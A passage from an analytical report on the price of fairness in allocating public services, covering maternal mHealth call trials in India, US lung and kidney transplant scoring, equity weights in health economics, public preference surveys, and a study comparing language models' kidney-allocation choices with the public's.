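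Even a true improvement in both totals can harm individuals. If the number of flats stays the same, some people who would have received one under the old rule will not receive one under the new rule. The service will have to explain to these people why they lost a home or their place in a queue while group averages rose.

### Trade-offs too small to detect

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, went further and found almost no trade-off even after building good models. They examined four cases in which an organisation can help only the people or places at highest risk:

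| Setting | Risk to predict | Number selected | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Serious safety violation | Depends on staff | Richer and poorer areas |
| School support, El Salvador | Dropping out | 10,000 students | Students too old for their grade, and others |
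| Online fundraising for US classrooms | Project fails to reach its target | 1,000 projects | Poorer and richer schools |

They measure efficiency by precision, the share of those selected who turn out to have the problem, and fairness by equal recall, which means that the service finds the same share of the people with the problem in every group. They trained models on past data, set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall, and tested these cut-offs on a later period.

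Without the adjustment, recall differed greatly between groups. In Kansas it was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the gap in El Salvador reached 250%. Separate cut-offs removed most of the gaps, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the Kansas programme moves 50 of its 500 places from one group to another. The people who lose their places had a 55% risk of a jail booking, and those who gain them have a 50% risk. Precision then falls by 50 × 0.05/500, or half a percentage point, although a tenth of the places have gone to different people. The loss is small because the programme is so small that many people on both sides of the cut-off have a high risk. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest this explanation, and expect larger trade-offs where a programme can reach more people or where the model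 predicts much less accurately for one group.

Their results are consistent with many services being inside the frontier. The San Jose model was 30% more precise on past data than the city's own system for ranking properties, a far larger change than equalising recall made. Even so, a change of one percentage point amounts to 5 people in Kansas and 100 students in El Salvador. The data also covered only a few periods in some settings, so the lack of a statistically significant difference is weaker evidence than the small size of the changes.

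A more serious limit is that precision measures whether the programme found people with a problem, not whether it helped them. Suppose that outreach would prevent a booking for 40% of the at-risk people who lost their places in the example, but for only 10% of those who gained them. Reallocating the 50 places would then reduce the number of bookings they prevent from 11 to 2.5, although precision would still fall by only half a point. If the response rates were reversed, the same reallocation would prevent more bookings. Rodolfa and colleagues also look at one selection at a time, so their results leave out any effect on who needs help later. They make a good case that need can be detected equally across groups with little loss of precision, but they don't show how equalising access or outcomes would affect the total benefit from help.

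### When the records measure the wrong thing

All of these estimates depend on an outcome that somebody chose to record. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used algorithm in American health care used spending as a proxy for need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier than they were.

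A proxy like this can make a fairer allocation appear to reduce the total benefit when it does not. Suppose a clinic has 100 places in a care programme. Each place prevents 10 days of illness if it goes to a patient in group 1 and 12 days if it goes to a patient in group 2. However, the health system spends $100 per day of illness on group 1 and $50 on group 2.

| Who gets the 100 places | Spending saved | Days of illness prevented |
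|---|---|---|
| Group 1 only | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| Half to each group | $80,000 | 1,100 |
| Group 2 only | $60,000 | 1,200 |

Giving every place to group 2 would prevent the most illness. An equal split would prevent 8.3% less than that, but 10% more than giving every place to group 1. A planner who counts spending would give every place to group 1 and calculate that an equal split loses 20% of the possible benefit. A frontier drawn from the spending records would slope the wrong way, so the planner would believe that each place given to group 2 reduced the total benefit.

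The error can also make fairness seem to require no loss of efficiency. In the Los Angeles records, a person who sleeps outdoors and avoids shelters and outreach workers counts as a success. If members of one group were more likely to avoid these services, their recorded outcomes would be better than their actual outcomes. A rule requiring equal outcomes might then appear to be met already, even though the group was worse off. Similarly, jail bookings in Kansas depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest, so equal recall for bookings may not mean equal recall for mental-health needs.

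Better statistics on the same records cannot correct a bias in how outcomes were recorded. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues checked whether their models predicted equally well for each racial group, and found few differences except in a small group with too little data. That check compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so a model can pass it by reproducing the bias. A service can instead measure the outcome it cares about for a random sample of people, for example by visiting former clients to see where they live, and then recalculate the price of fairness with that measure.

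## Evidence from systems in use

A service that runs two allocation rules side by side can observe the outcomes of each, without estimating missing outcomes from old records. The trials and monitoring reports described here were mainly meant to establish whether a new system worked at all, so their evidence on how much efficiency is lost by making allocation fairer is largely incidental.

### Three ways to run a phone programme

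The field study by Mate and colleagues began on 26 April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 23,003 women to three groups of almost equal size. All the women kept getting the recorded messages, and any of them could request a call from a health worker. Staff made no other calls to the first group. They phoned women in the second group in order of enrolment, a rule known as round robin, and phoned the women in the third group who had the highest Whittle index. Staff made the same number of calls to the second and third groups and did not know which group a woman belonged to.

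Listening usually declines over time, so the study counted each week's "engagement drops", the number of women listening at the start minus the number listening that week. Preventing one drop therefore means one extra week of listening.

| Group | Engagement drops over seven weeks | Drops prevented | Share of the Whittle policy's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra calls | 1,944 | 0 | 0 |
| Round robin | 1,843 | 101 | 16% |
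| Whittle index | 1,322 | 622 | 100% |

Round robin, or taking turns, gives everyone equal access, so the last two rows roughly show how much efficiency is lost to fairness. Round robin lost 84% of the gain from calling, but this was only about 2% of total reward. The share is small because about 3,600 women in each group were already listening when the study began, and most weeks of listening would have happened without the calls.

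Both figures are very uncertain. The difference between the two calling rules was 521 weeks of listening, with a p-value of 0.098. This implies a 95% confidence interval from about −100 to 1,140 weeks (roughly −0.4% to 4.8% of total reward), which excludes a very large loss of total reward but includes zero.

Round robin also poorly represents a well-designed fair policy. In the first week, 36% of its calls went to women who were already listening, while all of the Whittle policy's calls went to women who were not. A rule that took turns only among women who had stopped listening might have lost less. Round robin also did not achieve equal access in the time available. Only about a fifth of each group received a call, and under round robin these were the women who had enrolled first.

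### Later trials

The next trial compared two ways of training the same kind of policy. The older, two-stage method, called predict-then-optimise, aims to predict each woman's transition probabilities as accurately as possible. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to make predictions that lead to good choices of whom to call, even if the predictions are less accurate. Verma and colleagues describe the trial, which had 3,000 women in each of three groups. Two groups each received 300 calls a week for six weeks, and the third received none. The decision-focused policy prevented 560 drops and the two-stage policy 181, compared with 1,765 drops in the group that received no calls.

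The two training methods differed by 0.13 weeks of listening per woman, compared with a gap of 0.07 between the Whittle policy and round robin in the 2021 study. The trials differed in budget and length, but the comparison suggests that a service could lose as much listening through a badly trained model as through strict turn-taking. "The Whittle policy" is also an unreliable benchmark, since a two-stage policy reduced drops by 32% in 2021 but by only 10% in the later trial, even though the later trial had nearly three times as many calls per woman.

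SAHELI, the system that grew out of this research, went into regular use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, describe about 20,000 new enrolments a month and a budget of 1,000 calls a week. At that rate, at least three quarters of the women who enrol would never be called, even if no woman was called twice.

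In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether more listening leads to better health, in a larger trial of 34,453 women in three cohorts, with calls between February and April 2024. Listening fell by 8.5% in the control group and rose by 3.6% among the women who received calls. Interviewers later asked women from both groups about their health knowledge and habits. In the first two cohorts, 30.6% of the women who had received a call were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of similar women in the control group. For iron, it was 28.3% compared with 23.4%. More of the women who had received a call also knew their baby's birth weight. There were no significant differences in the third cohort.

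These health results are encouraging but weak. Dasgupta and colleagues compared 22 answers and found p-values below 0.05 for two, calcium and birth weight, when about one would be expected by chance. The treated group also included only women who had picked up the health worker's call, while the control group had no such filter. Women who answer calls from a health programme may be more likely to follow its advice anyway, although everyone in the comparison had answered the survey call. A frontier that measures total reward in weeks of listening could look different if it measured health instead.

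### Who received the calls

In the 2021 study, the researchers sorted women into 40 clusters by how their listening tended to change. The Whittle policy chose women from only four clusters in the first week and seven in the second, while round robin reached 20. The Whittle policy favoured clusters where a call was likely to succeed. Among women who had not been listening when staff phoned them in the first week, 31.2% were listening by the seventh week under the Whittle policy and 13.7% under round robin.

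ARMMAN's staff were less happy with the selection when they looked at need. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, used a risk score from 0 to 3 to study a 2021 deployment. A woman gets one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. A large share of the calls went to women who scored 0 or 1. According to ARMMAN, these women have other sources of support and less to gain.

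In simulations by Jain and colleagues, a simple manual adjustment of the rewards to favour high-risk women left 388 of 597 high-risk women with no chance of a call. Their method, which learns the rewards from a manager's instruction such as "move calls from low-risk to high-risk women", left seven without a chance. They had not yet put it into use.

Checks on who gets selected can also be too coarse to reveal a problem. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that, in a simulation, 94% of the mothers selected by either training method were below the poverty line, and that ARMMAN's staff found no specific bias. But about 90% of all mothers in the programme are below that line, so the 94% figure is little help in judging which of them the policy favours. Women who had already given birth, however, made up 13% of those selected by the two-stage method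 and 2.8% of those selected by the decision-focused one. A technical change to the training thus shifted selection from new mothers towards pregnant women, although nobody had decided that pregnant women should have priority.

In regular use, SAHELI also allows each woman only one call. ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change. The one-call limit prevents the same few people from receiving help repeatedly, an outcome that worried researchers in simulations, but it does not determine which women get a call.

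### A composite score for lungs

The United States changed how it ranks patients for donated lungs on 9 March 2023. The old system sorted patients into classes and ranked everyone in a higher class ahead of everyone in a lower one. The new system, called continuous distribution, gives each patient a composite allocation score, a weighted sum of ratings. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules, publishes the weights, so the trade-offs between urgency, expected benefit and access are explicit.

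Valapour and colleagues explain that OPTN ran several rounds of preference exercises to set the weights. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) shows an interactive dashboard that accompanied these exercises. Users could change the weights, see how patients' rankings changed, and compare them with the rankings under the old rules. The presentation also lists the new score's expected effects: more patients surviving a year on the waiting list and two years after a transplant, smaller differences between regions, and more transplants for children. On these projections, the new score would improve both efficiency and fairness, as it can when the old rules are inside the frontier.

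OPTN has since raised the weight on placement efficiency, which rewards short journeys for the organ, from 10% to 15% and reduced the other weights in proportion. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, describes the change in *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. The table shows the effect on two invented patients with ratings between 0 and 1. Patient A is more urgent and harder to match, and patient B is closer to the donor.

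| Part of the score | Original weight | New weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Biology (blood type, height, antibodies) | 15 | 14.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Access (children, past living donors) | 25 | 23.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
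| Score with original weights | | | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Score with new weights | | | 32.3 | 34.7 |

Patient A comes first with the original weights and patient B with the new ones. A shift of five points is enough to reverse the order, even though A still rates higher on urgency and biology. (OPTN also replaced the scale that turns distance into a rating, which the example ignores.)

### What happened after the change

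First-year results were good overall. HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that the transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. Removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years.

The score does not explain the whole rise in the transplant rate. The supply of donors also grew a great deal, according to the national transplant registry (SRTR) in its report for 2024, and more donors would have raised the rate under the old rules too. No part of the country kept those rules, so comparing the years before and after the change is not enough to separate the two effects.

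Results by group were more mixed. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the early evidence, finds signs of better access for short patients, women and some sensitised patients, whose antibodies make them hard to match. Patients with blood type O, highly sensitised patients and those at hospitals that turn down many offers still did worse than others. The OPTN (2024) report on the first year also found that the median time to transplant had increased for patients who needed a heart and lungs together.

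The case of blood type O in lung allocation shows how hard it can be to correct a disadvantage by adjusting weights. Type O patients need a type O donor, but patients of other types can often use type O lungs too. HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* records that OPTN changed the points for blood type on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the new system began. In April 2025 OPTN's lung committee considered another approach, which would give patients up to 10 points based on how many compatible donors someone of their height and blood type could expect (OPTN minutes, 2025). A month later, a member pointed out that type AB patients had higher transplant rates than the rest and wondered where type O donors' lungs were going (further OPTN minutes). In October 2025 the committee was still looking for ways to bring type O patients' transplant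 rates and waiting times closer to those of other patients (OPTN summary).

The increased weight on placement efficiency may work against that aim. RT Magazine reported on a Cleveland Clinic study which found that giving more weight to proximity lowered priority the most for hard-to-match patients, including those with type O blood. OPTN's board made the change through an emergency procedure, so it took effect before the public comment period, which closed on 3 July 2026. The Lung Transplant Foundation, which is campaigning against the change, says in *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) that the lung committee had unanimously opposed it and that early modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients on the waiting list.

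Shorter journeys are a kind of efficiency, but they differ from the total reward used in earlier sections. They may benefit patients as a whole if they prevent lungs from going to waste. If they mainly save effort, patients who are hard to match lose priority and the total benefit to patients may not rise. A frontier for this decision would need separate axes for survival, access and logistics.

### Kidneys

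Lungs were the first organ to move to a composite score, so most of the evidence on such scores in use concerns lungs. The status of the kidney rules in late 2026 is less clear. Congress was considering transplant reform, and on 24 November, in *Kidney Patients Praise Congress for Transplant Reform Action* (2026), the American Association of Kidney Patients welcomed the reform's progress. That alone does not settle how kidney patients will be ranked.

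A ranking covers only the people who reach the waiting list. NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026) reports that nearly half of Americans with kidney failure whose doctors refer them for a transplant never begin the assessment. Suppose 70% of referred patients in one group reach the list and 40% in another, and a perfectly fair ranking gives everyone on the list a 40% chance of a kidney. A referred patient's chance of a kidney is then 28% in the first group and 16% in the second. The price of fairness calculated from the waiting list would leave out this gap.

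The data used to rank patients can also be disputed, and a ranking that treats equal test results equally can still be unfair if the tests are biased. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* describes a proposed class action alleging that a race-based adjustment to the measurement of kidney function prolonged Black patients' waits. The defendant, the United Network for Organ Sharing, replies that its policy did not specify how hospitals should calculate kidney function.

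### Why results depart from the plan

A service can fail to reach the people its policy selects. In the 2024 trial, the policy selected 4,495 women, and 3,469 of them (77%) answered the health worker's call. At that rate, a guaranteed 2% weekly chance of being selected would give a woman a 1.5% chance of a conversation. The shortfall will also differ between groups if some women share a phone or often lack a signal. If 90% of one group and 60% of another answer, equal selection gives the first group 50% more help. A service that wants equal access has to decide whether to equalise call attempts or conversations.

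People can also depart from the ranking. Hospitals sometimes decline an organ on a patient's behalf, so patients at cautious hospitals can do worse under the same score. Organs also sometimes skip patients higher on the list. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, this practice was one reason for the new lung weights. OPTN in effect moved the official policy closer to what was easier to carry out. An evaluation that assumed everyone followed the ranking would have missed both the departures and their effect on the weights.

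The people a service reaches may differ from those in its past data. In the 2024 trial, the third cohort listened more than the other two even without calls. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that this is why extra calls had no clear effect on its answers to health questions. Network failures caused sudden peaks and dips in the listening records that were unrelated to the women's interest, so SAHELI's developers removed these patterns from the training data. Removing them makes the model more accurate, but if failures are more common in poor districts, the model also has less data on the women who live there.

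Of the 34,453 women in the 2024 trial, 14,483 had become inactive before the selection. A woman was eligible for a call only if she had answered at least one recorded message in the previous four weeks. This requirement avoids wasting calls on dead numbers, but it also excludes women who have disengaged completely, and no fairness rule applied to the remaining women can protect them.

The problem is greater in Kilkari, a much larger Indian programme of recorded health messages. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) explains that Kilkari automatically drops some subscribers because it lacks the resources to keep calling wrong or disconnected numbers. *Bayesian Collaborative Bandits with Thompson Sampling for Improved Outreach in Maternal Health* (2024) reports that researchers have no demographic data on its subscribers. Without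 these data, nobody can check how a policy treats different groups, let alone draw a frontier between their outcomes.

Capacity also varies. Staff made about 225 calls a week for 7,668 women in the 2021 study and 300 a week for 3,000 women in the trial of decision-focused learning. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes a follow-up in May 2022 with 175 calls a week for a cohort of 15,000. Guaranteeing each woman a 1% chance of a call each week would have used about a third of the calls in the 2021 study but only a tenth in the trial of decision-focused learning. If a service set its guarantee when it had plenty of staff, losing a few of them could move it to a very different point on the frontier.

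### A trial that would measure the price

To measure the price of fairness in the field, a service could randomly assign people to two policies from its planned frontier, one utilitarian and one with a fairness constraint. Both groups would get the same number of calls per person, and the planner would use the same predictions for both, so only the fairness constraint would differ. Adding a third group that gets no calls would let the service measure the gain from calling and work out what share of it is lost to the constraint.

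The 2021 study has this structure, except that its fair policy was a simple manual routine, not a point on a frontier. The later ARMMAN trials compared ways of training a model, or compared calls with no calls, and none randomised between two points on a frontier.

The main obstacle is the number of women a trial would need. Suppose the fair policy loses 10% of the gain, a modest loss compared with those in the simulations. With the gain and random variation seen in 2021, a trial would need about 1.5 million women in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss. A service could detect a change in fairness more easily because it can count exactly how many calls each group of women receives.

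A better comparison would need fewer women. Dasgupta and colleagues also ran their selection algorithm on the control group, without making the calls, to find the women it would have chosen. A fairness trial could run both policies on everyone and compare only the women about whom the policies disagree. The others would get the same treatment under either policy and add only noise. If the policies disagreed about 5% of the women, the trial would need about 77,000 women per group. At SAHELI's rate of enrolment, filling two groups would take about eight months. This method works best when each woman can receive only one call, because her first call then cannot affect whether she is chosen later.

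If even that is too many, the service can set a limit on the loss in advance, such as 5% of total reward, and test whether the loss is below it. This trial can be much smaller, and it tests what a manager is more likely to want to know.

Organ allocation is harder to randomise because all patients draw on the same supply. OPTN could choose between two sets of weights at random each time a donor became available, but a patient who received a lung under one set would no longer be waiting under the other, so each policy would change the other's waiting list. Using one set of weights for several months and then the other would reduce this problem but not remove it, because patients would often still be waiting when the weights changed. OPTN would also have to tell patients that their ranking depended partly on the date.

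## How people choose a point on the frontier

A trial or simulation can measure how much total reward is lost under a fairer policy, but someone still has to decide whether the fairness is worth that loss. Health economists have developed several ways to put this decision to a committee, and one invented example is enough to compare them. A health service covers 1,000 people in deprived areas, who can each expect 60 years of healthy life, and 1,000 people in better-off areas, who can each expect 72. It can afford one of two schemes to remind people about cancer screening.

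| Scheme | Healthy years gained, deprived group | Healthy years gained, better-off group | Total | Gap per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 years |
| Universal reminders | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 12.4 years |
| Targeted reminders | 600 | 200 | 800 | 11.6 years |

Cookson and colleagues describe a similar real comparison of reminders for bowel cancer screening, in which the targeted strategy produced less total health but reduced inequality more.

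### Counting the health forgone

The simplest approach is to impose a fairness constraint and count the health lost as a result. If the service rules out any scheme that widens the gap, it must reject universal reminders and lose 200 healthy years. A committee that accepts this loss shows roughly how much it values the constraint.

The committee can also use the count to notice when a constraint is stricter than necessary. If the service could run each scheme in half of its districts, both groups would gain 450 years, the gap would stay at 12 years, and the loss would be only 100. South Africa's rule of treating all eligible HIV patients or none had a similar defect. Cookson and colleagues report that even with a budget of $12 billion, the rule stopped the service from giving second-line drugs to only some of the patients who needed them, although doing so would have produced more health.

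### Equity weights

With an equity weight, a year of health counts for more in one group than in another. If the deprived group has a weight of w, universal reminders score 300w + 700 and targeted reminders score 600w + 200. The two scores are equal when w is about 1.67. The committee can therefore choose without an exact weight, by deciding whether a healthy year in the deprived group is worth more or less than 1.67 healthy years in the better-off group.

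Cookson and colleagues recommend using weights to explore what different value judgements imply, rather than basing the decision on one fixed set of weights. Some health systems already do something similar. Dutch analysts test how their results change when they give more weight to severe illness, and a Norwegian committee proposed in 2014 that the acceptable price of a treatment should depend on which of three severity classes the disease falls into.

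The break-even weight can change a great deal once the analyst accounts for how a policy is funded. Suppose targeted reminders cost more than universal ones, and the service pays the difference by closing a clinic that gave the deprived group 250 healthy years. The group's net gain from targeting is then 350 years, only 50 more than from universal reminders, and the break-even weight rises from 1.67 to 10.

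### Aversion to inequality

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how much health each group gains from a programme and loses from whatever the programme displaces. It then adds these changes to the health that people already have. To rank the results, an analyst can use the Atkinson index, which depends on a parameter ε for aversion to inequality:

h\* = [ (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε)) for ε ≠ 1, and A = 1 − h\*/h̄.

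Here hᵢ is the lifetime health of person i, h̄ is the average, and A is the index. h\* is the level of health that, if everyone had it, would make the outcome just as good as the actual distribution. ε affects the ranking of policies in the same way as α does in alpha-fairness.

| Scheme | Average | h\* at ε = 2 | h\* at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.00 | 65.45 | 64.92 |
| Universal reminders | 66.50 | 65.92 | 65.36 |
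| Targeted reminders | 66.40 | 65.89 | 65.40 |

Universal reminders are better at ε = 2 and targeted reminders at ε = 4, with the switch at about 2.8. A manager who kept α within the range of 0.5 to 2 that Bertsimas and colleagues suggested would therefore always choose universal reminders here. The two groups' lifetime health differs by only a fifth, so an α of 2 gives a weight of just (72/60)², or 1.44. The same α can be strongly egalitarian for one measure of benefit and mild for another.

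The choice also depends on whether the analyst applies the formula to lifetime health or only to the years the scheme adds. Universal reminders add 0.3 years per person in the deprived group and 0.7 in the other, while targeted reminders add 0.6 and 0.2. On these gains alone, universal reminders score higher at every value of ε, because the smaller of their two gains exceeds the smaller of targeting's (0.3 against 0.2), and the larger exceeds the larger (0.7 against 0.6). The case for targeting depends entirely on the deprived group's worse health at the start.

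Few committee members will have a view about ε, but they can say how much average healthy life they would give up to close the 12-year gap completely. An answer of about half a year corresponds to an ε of 2, about one year to an ε of 4, and two and a half years to an ε of 10.

### Choosing a benefits package in Ethiopia

Distributional analysis leaves out whether illness ruins people financially, which matters a great deal where patients pay for their own care. In *Balancing health and financial protection in health benefit package design*, Lofgren, Watkins and colleagues (2021) plotted a frontier for Ethiopia with deaths averted on one axis and protection from catastrophic health spending on the other. They considered 20 interventions that the government could provide free, such as vaccination, hypertension treatment and basic surgery. They counted spending on care as catastrophic when it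 exceeded 10% of a household's consumption per person.

Software first found the set of interventions that averted the most deaths on a budget of $40 million. It then traced the rest of the frontier by varying the minimum number of catastrophic medical bills that a set had to avert, and finding the set that averted the most deaths at each minimum. Each point is a complete package that the government could afford, so a minister can compare lists of services by the deaths and catastrophic bills each would prevent, without seeing a fairness weight.

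Lofgren and colleagues also worked out when the exact weight stops affecting the choice. With a budget of $10 million, the package that averts the most deaths is best for anyone who thinks averting one death is worth at least as much as averting 13 catastrophic cases. With $30 million, the threshold falls to 0.7 cases. Hardly anyone would value averting a death at less than that, so there is little point in surveying people about the exchange rate at $30 million. A survey would be more useful at $10 million, because some people might accept one more death to spare 13 families a catastrophic bill.

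A larger budget doesn't improve every service. In one single-goal run, raising the budget from $60 million to $65 million made a surgical package affordable, which would avert 50,364 catastrophic cases and 356 deaths. To pay for it, the software dropped skilled birth attendance and the screening of pregnant women for high blood pressure. A government that considered care in childbirth a basic entitlement would have to require the package to include it before running the software.

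The frontier is a demonstration, not a finished plan. It counts deaths but not disability. It shows how to weigh health against financial protection, but because it assumes that rich and poor households use each service equally, it doesn't show how either benefit would be shared between them.

### What the public chooses

A committee may want to know what the public would choose. In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) asked the public about a real frontier. GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance, finds many applicants through Google ads. In San Diego County, Spanish speakers are 23% of adults below the poverty line but made up only about 7% of the applicants reached by the ads, because Spanish speakers cost more to reach.

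The researchers ran English and Spanish campaigns to measure the trade-off. With one method of bidding for advertisements, spending the whole daily budget of about $400 on the English campaign would bring in 36 English-speaking and 3 Spanish-speaking applicants. Spending it all on the Spanish campaign would bring in 7 English-speaking and 13 Spanish-speaking applicants. If mixed budgets give results in between, as the researchers assume, reaching the 23% share requires spending about 42% of the budget on Spanish advertisements. The total then falls from 39 applicants a day to about 31, so the price of fairness is 20%.

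They then surveyed American Democrats and Republicans, 1,532 of whom passed attention and comprehension checks. Each respondent saw one of five frontiers, two of them based on the real campaigns, and chose one from every possible pair of six budget splits. On the steeper of the two real frontiers, an estimated 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans most preferred the split with the most applicants. On the flatter one, the figures were 26% and 46%. Most people in both parties were therefore willing to give up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers, but they disagreed on how many. In a direct choice on the steeper frontier, 58% of Republicans preferred the largest total to the 23% share.

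The result reversed when the researchers instead asked respondents to choose between helping one Spanish-speaking applicant and helping three or six English-speaking ones. A majority in both parties chose the larger number. Koenecke and colleagues consider this question a poor guide to policy, with good reason. Someone may value helping another Spanish speaker highly when very few are being helped and much less once their share is fair, and a question about a single applicant doesn't specify which situation applies. The six-to-one ratio was also harsher than the tradeoff on the frontier, where each additional Spanish speaker displaces about 2.9 English speakers between the two ends.

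The survey is harder to use for setting a weight. Support for the most efficient split was almost the same on both frontiers, although fairness reduced the total more on one of them. Respondents may have chosen a share that looked right and paid little attention to the applicants lost. The researchers had told them about the 23% figure, which gave them an obvious target. The researchers also did not offer the survey in Spanish or specifically recruit people on food assistance. GetCalFresh has since moved its budget to roughly the 23% benchmark.

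Two smaller surveys found a similar pattern. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) asked 136 Americans how to allocate free rides to court in an imaginary district where half the residents were Black and Black residents tended to live further from the courthouse. On average, members of both parties wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, though individual answers varied widely. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports a survey of 144 people on the same subject. Only 19% chose the policy that minimised jailing, and the most common choice matched the make-up of the population.

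Price lists, which ask people to make a series of choices between sums of money, come closer to producing a weight. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) describes a survey in Mexico that used them to ask which of two households should receive money. The households differed in one main respect, such as income or whether they were Indigenous. Suppose a respondent must give either 1,000 pesos to one household or a smaller sum to a poorer one, and chooses the poorer household whenever the smaller sum is at least 700. This implies that the respondent values a peso for the poorer household 1,000/700, or about 1.43, times as much as a peso for the other. The sample represented Mexico's computer users, so it probably missed many of the poorest people, whose weight the survey was used to estimate.

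We have less evidence about aversion to inequality in health itself. Reidpath, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2012), in *The fallacy of the equity-efficiency trade off*, found no credible body of research on how people want to balance health gains against equity. Asamani, Alugsi and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Equity and Efficiency in the Allocation of Health Resources*, cite a study in Afghanistan in which people cared most about equal opportunity to use modern treatment, and one in Ghana in which policymakers considered vulnerable groups alongside cost-effectiveness. Such findings help a committee choose what to equalise, but they do not give a value for ε.

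People may choose a point on the frontier by intuition rather than by calculating a trade-off. *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (2023) reports two experiments with descriptions of American schools that varied in test scores, equality of scores and cost. It concludes that people generally judge public programmes intuitively, and that the way officials present the information is likely to affect the judgement. A service that surveys the public should therefore ask the question in more than one way and check whether the answer changes.

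### Language models and transplant priority

Services might want to ask a language model instead, since it answers at once and costs little. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with people who had taken part in earlier studies. Each question described two patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The human participants had no specified medical training, as Fetzer (2026) explains in *Who gets the kidney?*, the university's own account, so the study doesn't show how models differ from doctors. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) nevertheless presented the results as a disagreement between AI and doctors.

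When one patient was better on every count, the models nearly always agreed with the public. They differed when each patient was better in some respect. In one test, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age before drinking habits but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient both drank often and had cancer in remission. Many models put drinking habits first. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, in effect giving age infinite weight relative to the other factors.

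The models also showed little of the public's disagreement. Across 14 questions, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for each of eight models. When the researchers offered a coin toss as a third option, people used it across most of the questions, but the models hardly ever did. A hospital that used such a model to settle close cases would favour the same kind of patient each time, although a sixth of the public would have chosen the other patient.

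Training four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people helped only partly. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58% of new decisions to 77%, about as well as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The trained models did sometimes choose the coin toss, but most of those choices were in cases where people had a definite preference, and the models missed over three quarters of the cases where people preferred to toss a coin.

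All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may answer differently. Even if a model matched the public's preferences perfectly, there might be some that a transplant service should refuse to act on. For example, many respondents favoured lighter drinkers, but a service would have to decide whether past drinking should count beyond its effect on the transplant's chance of success.

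### Is the trade-off a fallacy?

Reidpath and colleagues reject the idea of a trade-off between equity and efficiency. They argue that efficiency relates what goes into a system to the results people want from it, so it cannot be one of those results. If equity is one of a health service's goals, it belongs among the outputs, and the efficient service is the one that produces the best combination of health and equity from its budget. Setting equity against efficiency treats total health as the real goal and equity as a departure from it that has to be excused.

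In the screening case, if the service counts each healthy year in the deprived group twice, targeted reminders produce 1,400 weighted years and universal reminders 1,300. Targeting is then the efficient choice, and its 200 fewer unweighted years are not a loss of efficiency. Maximising total health is also a value judgement, so a committee should have to defend a weight of 1 as much as a weight of 2.

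The correction does not remove the conflict. Somebody had to choose the weight of 2, and the better-off group still gains 500 fewer years. Reidpath and colleagues accept this, since they call for a measure that combines health gains and equity, and they describe the choice between those two outputs as the true trade-off. The frontiers here use "efficiency" to mean total reward, so their objection is to the label on that axis.

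Asamani and colleagues claim that equity and efficiency are complementary. Some policies do serve both. Cookson and colleagues cite an estimate that a 50% rise in cigarette prices in China would add 79 million years of life in the poorest fifth of the population and 11 million in the richest. But several of Asamani and colleagues' examples suggest a trade-off. In Greece, remote hospital health centres wasted about a quarter of their resources in comparison with urban ones. In Afghanistan, staff cost $1.44 per visit at remote clinics and $0.97 elsewhere, so the same wages paid for about a third fewer visits at the remote clinics. They argue that savings in the cities could offset such losses. A health service should make those savings, but it would then have to choose between efficiency and equity again when deciding whether to spend the money in cities or in remote areas.

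### Thresholds in triage

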